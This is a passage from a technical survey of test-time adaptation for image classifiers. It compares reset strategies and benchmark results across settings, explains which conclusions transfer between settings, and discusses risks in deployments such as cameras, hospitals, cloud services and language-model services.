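$\mathcal C$ is the negative entropy of the averaged prediction. With 1,000 classes, it is −6.9 if the prediction is spread evenly and 0 if it falls entirely on one class. ASR resets the model when $\mathcal C$ rises above its own moving average. After each reset, the moving average restarts from a high value to prevent an immediate second reset.

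When the rise is larger, ASR also resets more of the network, starting from the output. If the proportion is one half in a 15-layer network, ASR restores the last eight layers. Lim's group cites research showing that damage from wrong labels begins in the layers near the output. The MEMO results also suggest this, since adapting only the early blocks was safe there.

ASR then adds a penalty to recover useful knowledge from before the reset. The penalty has the same form as EATA's, but pulls important weights towards an average of earlier adapted weights instead of the source weights.

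On CCC, adding ASR to ROID gave the following accuracies.

| Reset policy added to ROID | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.88% | 40.47% | 12.48% |
| RDumb | 49.69% | 40.05% | 15.41% |
| ASR | 51.41% | 42.80% | 22.21% |

Adding RDumb's resets to ROID, which already stays near the source weights, slightly reduced accuracy on the two easier levels and improved it only on the hard one. Adding ASR improved accuracy on all three levels. The largest gain was on the hard level, where Lim's group had also chosen ASR's constants, using 5% of one held-out run.

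In an ablation, both the timing of the resets and resetting only part of the network improved accuracy. Average accuracy over the three levels was 38.3% with the complete method, 35.9% when resets came every 20,000 steps regardless of the predictions, and 35.4% when every reset restored the whole network.

A fixed schedule can also suit one stream by chance. Lim's group randomized how long each corruption lasted on the hard level. ROID then scored 16.5% without resets, 16.0% with RDumb and 21.6% with ASR.

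ASR's detector cannot distinguish a collapsing model from a correct model whose inputs suddenly belong to fewer classes. If a vehicle leaves a town for a motorway, its model may predict mostly cars and trigger an unnecessary reset. A moving average adjusts to a lasting change in class frequencies, but not immediately. In one experiment, Lim's group lowered the detector's threshold to cause more false alarms, and accuracy improved. Batches with very uneven predictions may produce harmful updates even before the model collapses.

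The group tested batches of 16 to 128 images. With one image per batch, the average prediction is the prediction for that image, so $\mathcal C$ would be high whenever the model was confident. A single-sample system would have to average over recent inputs instead.

Iftee and colleagues argue that even ASR is harmful on cyclic streams because it erases knowledge the model will need again. Their method, SloMo-Fast, has a student and two teachers. The fast teacher is a moving average of the student. The slow teacher learns from class averages of confident features collected from the target stream, and is meant to retain what earlier domains have in common. SloMo-Fast makes predictions by adding the outputs of the student and the slow teacher.

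The table gives the methods' error rates on corruptions that return in cycles. It includes ReservoirTTA as an example of a method that keeps separate models for different domains.

| Method | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASR | 19.4% | 40.5% | 56.4% |
| PeTTA | 18.2% | 38.6% | 55.2% |
| ReservoirTTA | 14.6% | 31.4% | 52.4% |
| SloMo-Fast | 12.4% | 26.9% | 51.9% |

In the paper's main results, SloMo-Fast has an error of 14.6%, not 12.4%, on the cyclic CIFAR-10-C test and 27.5% on CIFAR-100-C. At 14.6%, it only ties with ReservoirTTA on CIFAR-10-C. The methods also differ in many ways besides resetting, so the table cannot show how much of ASR's error comes from lost knowledge.

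The cycles also seem to pose little risk of collapse. Tent's error was 34.7% on the cyclic CIFAR-100-C stream, compared with 62.2% on the ordinary sequence of 15 corruptions. Resets have little chance to help on a stream where even Tent stays stable. ASR improved from visit to visit in Lim's recurring ImageNet-C test, which contradicts the claim that its resets are harmful whenever conditions return.

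SloMo-Fast also resets some of its weights, using CoTTA's random restoration. Removing that step raised its error on the ordinary CIFAR-10-C sequence from 14.9% to 16.1%.

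## Which results carry over from one setting to another

When method A beats method B in a paper, an engineer can conclude that A will also beat B in a deployed system only if the system gives A the same information as in the paper, delivers inputs in a similar order, contains a similar network and faces a similar kind of shift. The engineer must also be able to tune A as well as the researchers did.

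Four claims about changes of setting are easy to confuse:

- A method that adapts to one input and then resets has the same average accuracy however the stream is ordered or batched.
- The best possible method does at least as well with more information as with less.
- A particular method may do worse with more information.
- The ranking of two methods may change with the setting.

All four claims are true. The ones about resets and the best method follow from the definitions of the settings, and a single counterexample is enough to prove each of the others.

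### Single inputs and full resets

Suppose a method receives input $x_i$, adapts, predicts and then restores its original state. Its prediction is $F(\theta_0,S,x_i,r_i)$, where $r_i$ stands for any random choices, such as the crops MEMO makes. Over $n$ inputs with true labels $y_i$, the average accuracy is

$$A=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\big[F(\theta_0,S,x_i,r_i)=y_i\big]$$

MEMO adapts to each test image separately, starting from the original weights each time, so the order and batching of the images don't change its predictions. Its accuracy on shuffled images therefore also holds for the same images sorted by class.

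The proof has four conditions.

1. The reset restores everything, including running averages, the optimiser's momentum and any stored inputs.
2. No layer computes statistics across images that the system happens to process together.
3. The random choices do not depend on an input's position. Repeated runs will still differ slightly, but the expected accuracy is the same.
4. Both streams contain the same inputs, and the system has time to adapt to each one.

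Test-time normalisation fails the second condition even though it keeps nothing between batches. Changing the order of whole batches does not affect its accuracy, but moving an image from one batch to another can.

Overall accuracy changes predictably when the mix of classes changes. Let $a_k$ be the accuracy on class $k$ and $w_k$ the share of inputs from that class. Then overall accuracy is $A=\sum_k w_k a_k$, and the $a_k$ stay the same as long as each class looks the same. A model that classifies 90% of cars and 60% of bicycles correctly has an accuracy of 75% on equal numbers of each and 84% when four in five inputs are cars.

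The simplest case is an unadapted model, which *UniTTA* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested on many arrangements of CIFAR-10-C. Its error stayed between 43.4% and 43.8% in the five arrangements with balanced classes and corruptions. When some corruptions were more common than others, it fell to 40.4% and 40.7%.

### The best method and the method in hand

Let $\mathcal F$ contain every method that uses only information $I$, and let $\mathcal F'$ contain every method that may use a larger set $I'$. Each method in $\mathcal F$ also belongs to $\mathcal F'$, since it can ignore the excess. Hence

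$$\max_{F\in\mathcal F'}A(F)\ \ge\ \max_{F\in\mathcal F}A(F)$$

provided that the stream, the scoring and the time limit are the same. This guarantees that a good method exists, but an operator may be unable to find it.

Rusak, Schneider and colleagues (2021), in *If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning*, write that using source data "should always result in better performance". Apart from ties, this is true of the best possible method, but not of the methods people use. On the corrupted CIFAR images, for example, Tent did better without source data than both domain-adaptation methods did with it.

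An operator also has to recognise harmful information in order to ignore it. *Better Practices for Domain Adaptation* (2023) tested rules for choosing a method's hyperparameters without labels, resetting the model after every batch. Tent did well under several of these rules on CIFAR-10-C. On Office-Home, even the best possible choice improved on the unadapted model by only 2–3%, and the rules failed to select the unadapted model when adaptation did harm.

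SHOT's error on CIFAR-10-C was higher with several passes over the test data than with one. This is weak evidence that more information can make a method worse, because the two runs may have differed in other ways.

The order of the inputs alone can reverse the ranking of two methods. In the earlier example of two classes centred on +1 and −1, suppose a shift adds 1 to every value. The unadapted model gets half of the second class wrong, so its error is 25%. Test-time normalisation removes the shift from balanced batches and reduces the error to 2.3%. If the same inputs arrive sorted by class, normalisation has an error of 50%, while the unadapted model stays at 25%.

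The order of inputs cannot change which of two single-input methods scores higher if both reset after each input, but the mix of inputs can. If method A is four points better than method B in fog and two points worse in clear weather, A leads overall only when fog makes up more than a third of the stream.

### Thirteen methods in one benchmark

Before 2023, researchers mostly tested online methods on corruptions and offline methods on natural shifts, so nobody could compare the two kinds of method fairly. In *Benchmarking Test-Time Adaptation against Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Yu, Sheng and colleagues (2023) ran 13 methods on five datasets with shared code. They tuned every method by grid search on one task per dataset (Gaussian noise for the corruption datasets), but tried fewer settings for slow methods such as CoTTA and MEMO.

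The table gives accuracy at the highest severity. Among the methods new here, T3A replaces the classifier's weights with class prototypes built from test features. NRC and PLUE use the predictions of neighbouring inputs. AdaContrast combines pseudo-labels with contrastive learning, which trains the network to produce similar features for two views of the same image.

| Method | Data used | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C | ImageNet-C |
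|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | None | 56.5% | 53.6% | 18.2% |
| Mixed statistics | One image, then reset | 69.7% | 55.4% | 24.1% |
| MEMO | One image, then reset | 69.0% | 59.1% | 24.8% |
| Test-time normalisation | Current batch | 79.0% | 63.9% | 31.7% |
| LAME | Current batch | 56.4% | 32.6% | 18.0% |
| Tent | One pass | 79.8% | 68.3% | 43.8% |
| T3A | One pass | 61.2% | 37.7% | 18.1% |
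| CoTTA | One pass | 80.7% | 64.4% | 38.9% |
| EATA | One pass | 81.5% | 68.7% | 48.3% |
| SAR | One pass | 82.0% | 68.4% | 45.9% |
| SHOT | Whole set | 80.8% | 69.9% | 45.1% |
| NRC | Whole set | 82.1% | 66.8% | 32.1% |
| AdaContrast | Whole set | 84.2% | 67.5% | 27.5% |
| PLUE | Whole set | 82.3% | 63.9% | 18.9% |

Normalisation results obtained with batches do not carry over to single inputs. On CIFAR-10-C, normalisation with batches of 64 beat its single-image variant by 9.3 points. The single-image variant also mixes in source statistics, but the mixing does not explain the gap, because normalisation with mixing scored 79.1% with batches of 64.

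On ImageNet-C, EATA beat all four offline methods with a single pass, so being offline does not reliably make a method more accurate. This result is consistent with the inequality above, because an operator with the whole test set could also run EATA.

Yu's group also let the online methods make ten passes over the test set.

| Method | CIFAR-10-C, 1 pass | 10 passes | CIFAR-100-C, 1 pass | 10 passes | ImageNet-C, 1 pass | 10 passes |
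|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tent | 79.8% | 81.7% | 68.3% | 69.1% | 43.8% | 44.9% |
| T3A | 61.2% | 58.9% | 37.7% | 39.5% | 18.1% | 19.4% |
| CoTTA | 80.7% | 84.1% | 64.4% | 68.2% | 38.9% | 46.6% |
| EATA | 81.5% | 82.9% | 68.7% | 69.6% | 48.3% | 51.0% |
| SAR | 82.0% | 82.6% | 68.4% | 70.0% | 45.9% | 50.0% |

Accuracy rose in 14 of the 15 comparisons. T3A's accuracy fell by 2.3 points on CIFAR-10-C, which is a more reliable counterexample than SHOT's because one group ran both versions with the same code.

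An improved average can hide large drops in accuracy on individual corruptions. On a vision transformer, ten passes raised Tent's average accuracy on ImageNet-C from 51.1% to 53.2%, but its accuracy fell from 18.7% to 0.9% on snow and from 20.0% to 0.5% on frost. The unadapted transformer had 15.8% on snow and 26.6% on frost, so an operator who expects those conditions would do far better not to adapt the model at all than to run Tent for ten passes.

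### Why Tent and CoTTA change places

On ImageNet-C, Tent led CoTTA by 4.9 points after one pass and trailed it by 1.7 after ten. A plausible reason is that CoTTA's teacher updates slowly. If $\alpha$ is 0.999, the source weights still make up 46% of the teacher after one pass through 50,000 images in batches of 64, but less than 0.1% after ten. A short run would therefore end before CoTTA had finished adapting.

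Removing the resets between corruptions also reversed the ranking of Tent and CoTTA on one dataset, CIFAR-100-C. Tent's accuracy fell from 68.3% to 66.3%, while CoTTA's rose from 64.4% to 67.9%. This fits the same explanation, because a longer stream gives CoTTA's teacher more time to adapt. On ImageNet-C, both methods lost accuracy and Tent stayed ahead.

The concatenated corruptions in the RDumb study seem to show a more dramatic reversal.

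| ImageNet-C protocol | Study | Tent | CoTTA |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pass, reset at each corruption | Yu and colleagues | 43.8% | 38.9% |
| Ten passes, reset at each corruption | Yu and colleagues | 44.9% | 46.6% |
| One pass, no resets | Yu and colleagues | 37.1% | 33.6% |
| One pass, no resets, ten orders | Press and colleagues | 15.6% | 34.0% |

In the third row, Tent beat CoTTA without resets when Yu's group ran both methods. This is evidence against the conclusion a reader would probably draw from comparing only the first and last rows, that Tent wins with resets and CoTTA wins without them.

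The two studies are similar in most respects. Both used a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, batches of 64 and the 15 corruptions at the highest severity. Their unadapted models scored 18.2% and 18.0%, and their results for CoTTA nearly agree. But Press and colleagues kept the learning rates from the original papers and averaged over ten orders of the corruptions, while Yu's group tuned the methods and used one order. Tent's reported spread across the ten orders was only 3.5 points, so order is unlikely to explain a difference of 21.5 points. Tuning is the most likely cause, though a difference in stream length could have a similar effect.

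Results on CIFAR-100-C support this reading. When Tent ran through all 15 corruptions without resets, its error was 33.7% in Yu's benchmark, 62.2% in *SloMo-Fast* and 81.1% in *UniTTA*. The unadapted models had nearly the same error in all three studies, about 46%. Errors in Yu's benchmark and *UniTTA* also agreed to within about 0.1 points for test-time normalisation and 0.7 points for CoTTA. Tent's place in a ranking therefore depends partly on how well each group tuned it.

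In Press's study, the ranking of ETA and EATA reversed between two streams with the tuning held fixed. On the concatenated corruptions, ETA scored 43.8% and EATA 41.8%, so EATA's penalty on moving the weights seemed to hurt slightly. On the medium level of the longer CCC stream, ETA collapsed and EATA did not. The two streams also differ in other ways, so length may not be the only reason.

Some rankings do carry over. When Su and colleagues compared Tent, SHOT and TTAC on the snow corruption in CIFAR-10-C, TTAC had the lowest error and Tent the highest at all five severities. Only TTAC's first place is convincing, though, because SHOT's lead over Tent never exceeded about 0.2 points.

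### The same methods under different orders

*UniTTA* systematically varies the order of a stream by generating each image's class with a Markov chain, in which the next class depends only on the current one. After an image of class $i$, the next image has the same class with probability $\alpha_i$, and otherwise all other classes are equally likely. Runs of class $i$ therefore last $1/(1-\alpha_i)$ images on average.

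The probabilities $\alpha_i$ that an image of class $i is followed by another of the same class also determine how common each class is. If $\pi_i$ is the long-run share of class $i$, then $(1-\alpha_i)\pi_i$ is the same for every class. In the default correlated and uneven stream, the most common class has $\alpha=0.95$ and appears ten times as often as the rarest, so the rarest must have $\alpha=0.5$. Runs of the most common class average 20 images, and runs of the rarest average two. A second chain chooses the corruption in the same way.

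Du's group tested 24 of the 36 possible combinations. The table shows error on CIFAR-100-C for four of them. TRIBE, an earlier method for changing streams, keeps separate normalisation statistics for each class.

| Method | Shuffled classes, corruptions in blocks | Shuffled classes, mixed corruptions | Correlated classes, corruptions in blocks | Correlated and uneven classes, corruptions in blocks |
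|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 46.4% | 46.4% | 46.6% | 47.1% |
| Test-time normalisation | 36.2% | 46.5% | 76.6% | 64.4% |
| CoTTA | 32.7% | 43.0% | 78.3% | 65.7% |
| ROID | 29.9% | 36.8% | 71.1% | 55.3% |
| LAME | 48.2% | 47.5% | 34.1% | 37.4% |
| RoTTA | 33.5% | 46.5% | 39.0% | 37.8% |
| TRIBE | 33.1% | 45.7% | 34.7% | 32.7% |
| UniTTA | 44.2% | 48.9% | 24.5% | 25.8% |

When corruptions arrive in blocks, CoTTA beats LAME by 15.5 points if classes are shuffled but loses by 44.2 points if they are correlated. This reversal is strong evidence against assuming that a ranking of methods on a shuffled stream will hold on a video feed.

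Du and colleagues conclude that each method typically does best in the setting it was designed for, but their own results support this only loosely. On CIFAR-100-C, ROID beat CoTTA in CoTTA's own setting, where classes were shuffled and corruptions came in blocks, and LAME beat RoTTA in RoTTA's own setting, where classes were correlated.

The paper's method, also called UniTTA, normalises each image with statistics for its estimated domain and averages its features with those of the previous image. It had the lowest average error over the 12 combinations in the paper's main tables, but ten of those have correlated classes. In the other two, which have shuffled classes, it did worse than plain test-time normalisation, so the average depends heavily on which streams the benchmark includes.

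LAME lowered accuracy on shuffled CIFAR-100-C from 53.6% to 32.6% in Yu's benchmark, a loss of 21 points. In *UniTTA* it lost less than two points on shuffled classes, and Boudiaf and colleagues had reported losses of about half a point at worst on other datasets. LAME's assumption about neighbours predicts a loss, but the size of the 21-point drop probably also reflects particular settings or code.

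Hao Zhao and colleagues introduced the TTAB benchmark in *On Pitfalls of Test-Time Adaptation* (2023) and used it to test ten methods on several kinds of shift. According to *BoTTA* (2025), a later benchmark for small devices, the TTAB results showed that the methods were sensitive to hyperparameters, depended on the model and had limited robustness.

### Corruptions, natural shifts and other networks

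Yu's group also tested methods on Office-Home and on DomainNet126, which contains photographs, paintings, clip art and sketches of 126 classes. The table gives average accuracy.

| Method | Office-Home | DomainNet126 |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 59.8% | 56.7% |
| MEMO | 58.8% | 55.3% |
| Test-time normalisation | 59.3% | 59.0% |
| EATA | 60.7% | 60.9% |
| CoTTA | 60.5% | 61.0% |
| CoTTA, ten passes | 61.3% | 66.3% |
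| T3A | 63.8% | 61.3% |
| T3A, ten passes | 64.8% | 60.4% |
| AdaContrast | 67.6% | 69.2% |
| NRC | 69.6% | 65.8% |

The ranking is almost the reverse of the one on ImageNet-C. T3A goes from worst to best among the online methods. NRC trailed EATA by 16.2 points on ImageNet-C but leads it by 8.9 on Office-Home. Test-time normalisation gained at least 10 points on every corruption set, but it gains 2.3 on DomainNet126 and loses half a point on Office-Home.

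Yu and colleagues suggest that natural shifts change the means and variances in the normalisation layers less than corruptions do. A sketch of a bicycle differs from a photograph mainly in what the lines represent, and rescaling channels cannot correct for that. However, the networks for these two datasets had an extra layer before the classifier, which Yu's group thinks helped T3A, so part of the reversal may be due to the network.

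Rusak's group found a similar gap on a ResNet-50. Self-learning, their term for methods such as pseudo-labelling and entropy minimisation, gave a relative reduction of 34% in mean corruption error on ImageNet-C, but only 15% in error on the artistic images of ImageNet-R. On a much larger EfficientNet, the reductions were 22% and 26%, so the gains were no longer smaller on ImageNet-R. Error on the difficult photographs of ImageNet-A still fell by only 10%.

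A failure on one network may also be specific to one method. Test-time normalisation again did not help on a network trained on Instagram images, but pseudo-labelling with a loss that tolerates wrong labels reduced that network's mean corruption error from 51.7 to 40.9. In Yu's experiments on ImageNet-C, NRC did better than PLUE with a ResNet-50 (32.1% against 18.9%) but worse with a transformer (13.6% against 42.9%).

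Rusak and colleagues are right to object to comparisons with untuned baselines. AdaContrast's published advantage over Tent came from experiments that used Tent's default settings on new datasets. Entropy minimisation reached a mean corruption error of 51.6 on ImageNet-C when Rusak's group tuned it on four held-out corruptions, compared with 53.5 for Tent as published. The group also declines to compare its methods with MEMO, because MEMO adapts to only one image.

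### Deciding when to adapt

If neither rankings nor gains transfer reliably, a system might decide for each batch whether to adapt. *When Should We Intervene at Test Time?* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes a controller, PORTAL, that makes this decision using a few target labels. It holds the predictions of several candidates fixed, including those of the unadapted model, then requests labels for inputs on which the candidates disagree. It stops when more labels could not change the choice, or when they would probably cost more than they are worth.

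On PACS, which contains photographs, art, cartoons and sketches, one candidate combined test-time normalisation with predictions on mirrored images. It worked well when the domains arrived in blocks or mixed together. When images arrived grouped by class, its accuracy was 22.6%, against 50.9% for the unadapted model and 51.3% for the PORTAL controller. PORTAL prevented a large loss in that setting but barely improved on the unadapted model.

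PORTAL's protection reduces the gain when adaptation already works. On an ImageNet-C stream, always using the adapted candidate gained 1.4 points over the existing model, while selecting batch by batch gained 0.6. On CIFAR-10-C, the fixed combination scored 79.7% and PORTAL scored 79.3%, while a perfect choice for each batch would have scored 81.1%.

Labels can also mislead the controller if the labelled inputs are unrepresentative. Let $\Delta$ be the better candidate's true lead, $b$ the bias in its measured lead, $\sigma$ the standard deviation of one comparison and $m$ the number of labels. Under a normal approximation, the probability of choosing the worse candidate is

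$$\Phi\left(-\frac{\sqrt m\,(\Delta+b)}{\sigma}\right)$$

Suppose the better candidate leads by two points, but the bias makes it appear to trail by one. With $\sigma=0.5$, more labels again make the controller worse. It chooses wrongly 58% of the time after 100 labels and 98% of the time after 10,000.

PORTAL needs target labels, so it falls outside all the settings defined here. *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* (2026) is a controlled study of adapting CLIP, a model that matches images with text. It describes choosing the best kind of adaptation during use as an open problem.

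### Which transfers are valid

In the table, "invalid" means that the conclusion does not follow from the published result, though it may still be true. Apart from the changes listed in a row, everything stays the same.

| Inference | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A single-input method with full resets keeps its average accuracy in any order or batching | Valid | Each prediction depends only on its own input and the source model |
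| The ranking of two such methods survives a change of order | Valid | Neither method's accuracy changes |
| An operator with the whole test set can match an online result | Valid | The operator can run the online method and ignore later inputs |
| A single-input result predicts accuracy under new class frequencies | Conditional | The operator needs accuracy for each class, and each class must look the same |
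| A ranking of single-input methods survives a new mix of inputs | Conditional | It is certain only if one method leads in every part of the mix |
| More passes will improve an online method | Conditional | They usually did in Yu's tests, but T3A lost accuracy and Tent collapsed on snow |
| A tuned method will keep its lead | Conditional | The operator needs settings that suit the new stream, usually without labels to find them |
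| An offline result predicts online accuracy | Invalid | Offline predictions may depend on inputs that have not yet arrived |
| A batch result predicts single-input accuracy | Invalid | One image gives poor estimates of normalisation statistics |
| A result with resets at each corruption predicts accuracy without them | Invalid | Persistent weights carry errors, as well as useful changes, into the next corruption |
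| A short stream predicts accuracy on a long one when the weights persist | Invalid | Collapse may begin after the test ends, as ETA's did |
| A ranking on shuffled classes holds for correlated classes | Invalid | CoTTA and LAME changed places by a wide margin |
| A ranking on corruptions holds for natural shifts | Invalid | Correcting feature statistics helps much less, and T3A went from worst to best among online methods |
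| A ranking on one network holds for another | Invalid | Normalisation layers and learned features differ, and NRC and PLUE changed places |
| A ranking without a time limit holds under one | Invalid | Slow methods miss inputs or answer late, which reversed many rankings in tests by Sreeram and colleagues |

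## Which setting a deployed system is in

To place a system in a setting, an engineer has to answer the five questions for the system as it will run, which may differ from how its method was tested. The table does this for six typical designs rather than particular products. The measurements cited for them all come from research experiments.

| System | Kept from source | Passes | Inputs per step | Order | Weights |
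|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle or fixed camera | Whatever the developer supplies | One | One frame or a short batch | Correlated and changing, often returning | Kept, perhaps with resets |
| Hospital that adapts before switching on | Usually the supplier's weights | Several | Batches from the collected scans | Steady while scanner and patients stay the same | Changed once, then frozen |
| Speech recogniser | Weights | Current utterance only | One utterance | No effect | Reset after each utterance |
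| Cloud image service | Whatever the operator has | One | A batch from many users | Mixed domains, varying classes | Kept on each server |
| Language model, one request | Weights | Current request only | One request | No effect | Discarded after the answer |
| Language model, pooled questions | Weights | Several | Batches from the pool | Chosen by the operator | Kept |

### Vehicles and fixed cameras

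A camera produces one stream in which neighbouring frames usually show the same objects. At 30 frames per second, a batch of 64 frames takes 2.1 seconds to collect, and a car at 100 km/h covers about 59 metres in that time. The car's system cannot wait for a full batch before labelling frames, although a fixed camera that counts visitors could. The car's system can still label each frame immediately and use stored frames to update the model later, if its processor has spare capacity.

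The evidence closest to deployment comes from streams with correlated classes, such as the KITTI driving footage on which Tent more than tripled the error, and from tests in which new data keep arriving while the method adapts. Results on shuffled images are a poor match for deployment. So are results from tests that reset the model at each corruption, because a deployed model gets no signal when conditions change, for example when a car enters a tunnel.

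Published streams are also short by the standards of a camera. The table converts some of them into video time.

| Stream | Images | Time at 30 frames per second |
|---|---|---|
| Guha Majumdar and Saha's test without collapse | About 16,000 | 9 minutes |
| One interval between RDumb resets | 64,000 | 36 minutes |
| 15 corruptions of CIFAR-10-C in sequence | 150,000 | 83 minutes |
| One CCC run | 7.5 million | 2.9 days |
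| One camera for a year | 946 million | 365 days |

A camera that adapts to one frame per second would take 87 days to use as many images as a CCC run, and its frames would be more varied. Slower updating therefore brings a camera closer to the tested range, but it also slows the camera's response to a sudden change.

A fixed camera records a cycle of day and night every 24 hours. RDumb would reset the model many times before the next night, erasing what it learned during the previous one. Tests with recurring conditions are more relevant to such a camera, although they reuse the same images in every cycle.

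### A hospital that adapts before switching on

A hospital that buys a scan classifier can collect unlabelled scans from its own machines, adapt the model to them over several passes, then freeze it and use it for later patients. This resembles offline adaptation, but researchers usually test offline methods on the same images the model adapted to, whereas the hospital needs accuracy on patients whose scans were not in the collection.

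The wildlife-camera experiment by Wu and colleagues is closer, because it adapted a model to 12 images per camera and then froze it. However, it relied on altered training, and a gain on animal photographs may not carry over to scans. Freezing can also preserve a fault, as it did in the *Tempora* test where Tent fell to chance accuracy.

In screening, few scans show disease. SHOT encourages predictions spread evenly across classes, so it could push the model to label healthy scans as diseased. A hospital that knows its approximate disease rate would do better with a method that accepts expected class proportions, such as the shape-moments method for segmentation.

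A hospital's image count can overstate how much independent information it has collected, because images from the same patient are often correlated. Suppose 20 patients each provide 100 image slices, with an average correlation of 0.5 between slices from one patient. For estimating a mean, the 2,000 slices are only about as informative as 40 independent ones.

The hospital's main advantage is having time to check the result. Doctors can label scans that the method did not adapt to and use them to compare the adapted model with the original. With 400 scans from different patients and an accuracy near 90%, the 95% margin of error is about three points. But only about 20 of those scans would show disease, so if the model detects 90% of diseased cases, the margin on that figure is about 13 points. The hospital would need to add known positive cases to the check.

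If the labels are used only to accept or reject the adapted model, the adaptation is still unsupervised. A new scanner or a different group of patients would make this check out of date.

### A speech recogniser that adapts to one utterance

A recogniser that adapts to one utterance and then restores its weights is in the same setting as MEMO. If the reset is complete and the network normalises each utterance separately, a developer can test the recogniser on recordings in any order.

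Image experiments cannot show how large the gain would be for speech, because sound needs different augmentations and speech models have different layers. A single utterance also contains less information than its length suggests, because its frames are correlated.

A recogniser can use the whole utterance only if it waits for the speaker to finish before producing any text. A system that displays words as the person talks and later corrects the first word is delaying its final answer, and its developer should measure the accuracy of both the initial and the corrected text.

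Adapting to a speaker is a different setting from adapting to an utterance, because the system has to keep the changes for the speaker's next sentence. Each speaker then has a separate stream and separate weights. For a model with 100 million parameters, storing 1% of them at four bytes each takes 4 MB per speaker. The system also has to know who is talking. If two people share an account, each will get adjustments meant for the other.

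### A cloud service whose batches mix users

An online service that classifies photographs often processes requests from different users together to use its processors more efficiently. If the model adapts at test time, one user's images can change another user's results.

In the earlier example of two classes centred on +1 and −1, a balanced batch of 64 images has a mean of about 0. If 16 of the images come from one user whose camera adds 2 to every value, the batch mean rises to 0.5, and test-time normalisation subtracts this from everyone's images. For the other users, error on the class centred on +1 rises from 2.3% to 15.9%, while error on the other class falls to 0.1%. These users have sent nothing unusual and cannot tell why their results changed.

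An attacker could choose inputs to cause such errors. In *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2025) cite research on malicious test inputs among the studies in which adaptation made a model less accurate than the unadapted one. If the service keeps the adapted weights, later users can also be affected.

Different designs allow different kinds of influence between users.

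| Design | Can affect others in the same batch | Can affect later users |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed weights and saved statistics | No | No |
| Test-time normalisation, nothing kept | Yes | No |
| Tent with layer normalisation, weights kept | No | Yes |
| Tent with batch normalisation, weights kept | Yes | Yes |
| MEMO, each image normalised separately | No | No |

The third row applies to a model that predicts before it updates, as Tent does by default. Resetting the model after each batch protects later users but not the other users in that batch.

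An operator can also keep separate batches and weights for each customer. This works for a factory that sends thousands of photographs a day. A customer who sends a single photograph would have a batch of one, so the service would need to use a method for single inputs or leave the model unadapted.

This service most closely matches the *UniTTA* stream with shuffled classes and mixed corruptions, where test-time normalisation did no better than the unadapted model.

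### Replicas and records

Large services run several copies of a model, called replicas, and divide requests among them. If each replica adapts to the requests it receives, their weights diverge, and a user who sends the same photograph twice may get two different answers.

Replicas can also fail separately. In the fog experiment by Hwang's group, ReCAP fell below 5% accuracy in 33 of 100 runs. If ten replicas each independently had that chance of failure, the probability that none would fail is $0.67^{10}\approx 2\%$. Averaging accuracy over the whole service can hide such a failure. If nine replicas are 70% accurate and one is at zero, the average is 63%, which an operator might attribute to difficult photographs.

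The operator could instead adapt one replica and copy its weights to the others. This keeps the answers consistent, but any collapse reaches every user, and an attacker's inputs have a wider effect.

Adaptation makes past answers harder to reproduce. An auditor can reproduce a fixed model's answer from the input and the version number. If updates to the weights persist between inputs, the auditor needs the weights as they were at the time of the prediction. With test-time normalisation, the auditor also needs the batch's means and variances, or the other users' inputs to recompute them.

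The storage is manageable if only a few weights change. A standard ResNet-50 has 53,120 scale and shift parameters in its batch-normalisation layers, which take about 0.2 MB at four bytes each. Saving them after each of a million updates would take about 212 GB, and saving the batch statistics as well would double that. A method that updates every weight, such as CoTTA, would need about 100 MB per copy, or about 100 TB for a million copies.

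Alternatively, the operator can save the inputs and repeat the updates from the last full reset. With RDumb's reset interval, this means at most 1,000 updates. But the operator has to keep users' photographs, and the calculations must give exactly the same results the second time. A method that resets after every input avoids most of this work, because the operator needs only the source weights, the input and any random choices to reproduce an answer.

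### Two kinds of language-model service

A language-model service may update some of its weights on the text of one request, answer that request and discard the changes. This is episodic adaptation to a single input, even if the request contains a long document and the method takes many gradient steps. Other people's requests cannot affect the answer if each request has its own temporary weights.

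Another service may collect unlabelled questions from many users and train on the whole pool. If it answers those questions only after training, the setting is offline. If the users already have their answers and only later users benefit, the model was adapted once and then frozen, as in the hospital case. A test that trains on unlabelled questions and scores the answers to the same questions is evidence only for offline use, because it does not show how well the model would answer a new question.

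Niu and colleagues would count the pooled service as test-time improvement only if the improvement becomes available during active deployment, for the current input or later in the same stream. If the improvement reaches users only through a separate offline process, they call it training-time amortisation.

They also separate test-time learning, which changes the model's state, from test-time scaling, which spends more computation on an answer. A service that samples several answers and picks the most common one uses scaling, so it has no adapted weights to reset. However, their definition of state includes external memory, so a service that saves notes about a user can carry the effects of old requests into new answers even though its weights never change.

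*Robust Question Answering against Distribution Shifts with Test-Time Adaptation* (Ye, Ding and colleagues, 2023) studies an online setting that neither service matches. Its models find an answer in a passage by predicting where the answer starts and ends. The model returns its predictions for each batch, then updates its weights and keeps the new weights for the next batch. This satisfies the causal condition, but the model uses each input more than once because it stores recent batches and trains on them again as new ones arrive.

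One method adds a second copy of the model, called the expert, whose predictions serve as labels for the adapted model. At each step, the expert keeps about 99% or even all of its previous weights, which holds it close to the source model. The adapted model skips labels that differ too much from its own predictions.

Ye and colleagues tested adaptation on corrupted questions, other languages and other subject areas. On average, it helped about as much as training methods designed to make the model more robust, and combining the two helped more. These results are evidence about a question-answering service with persistent weights. They do not show what either of the two services above would gain, and a model that marks passages differs considerably from one that writes its own answers.

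### Monitoring error without labels

An operator who keeps adapted weights needs to know when the model has become too inaccurate to use. Schirmer's group proposes an alarm that needs no labels from the stream. It tracks the average error of the successive models,

$$\bar R_t=\frac{1}{t}\sum_{k=1}^{t}R_k(p_k)$$

where $R_k(p_k)$ is the expected error at step $k$ of the model $p_k$ in use at that step. The alarm goes off when a lower bound on $\bar R_t$ exceeds an upper bound on the source model's error on source data, plus a tolerance that the operator chooses.

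The monitor flags an input as a likely mistake if the model's uncertainty, one minus its highest class probability, exceeds a threshold. Let $q_k$ be the share of inputs flagged at step $k$, $a_k$ the share flagged although the prediction is correct, and $b_k$ the share that are wrong but not flagged. Then

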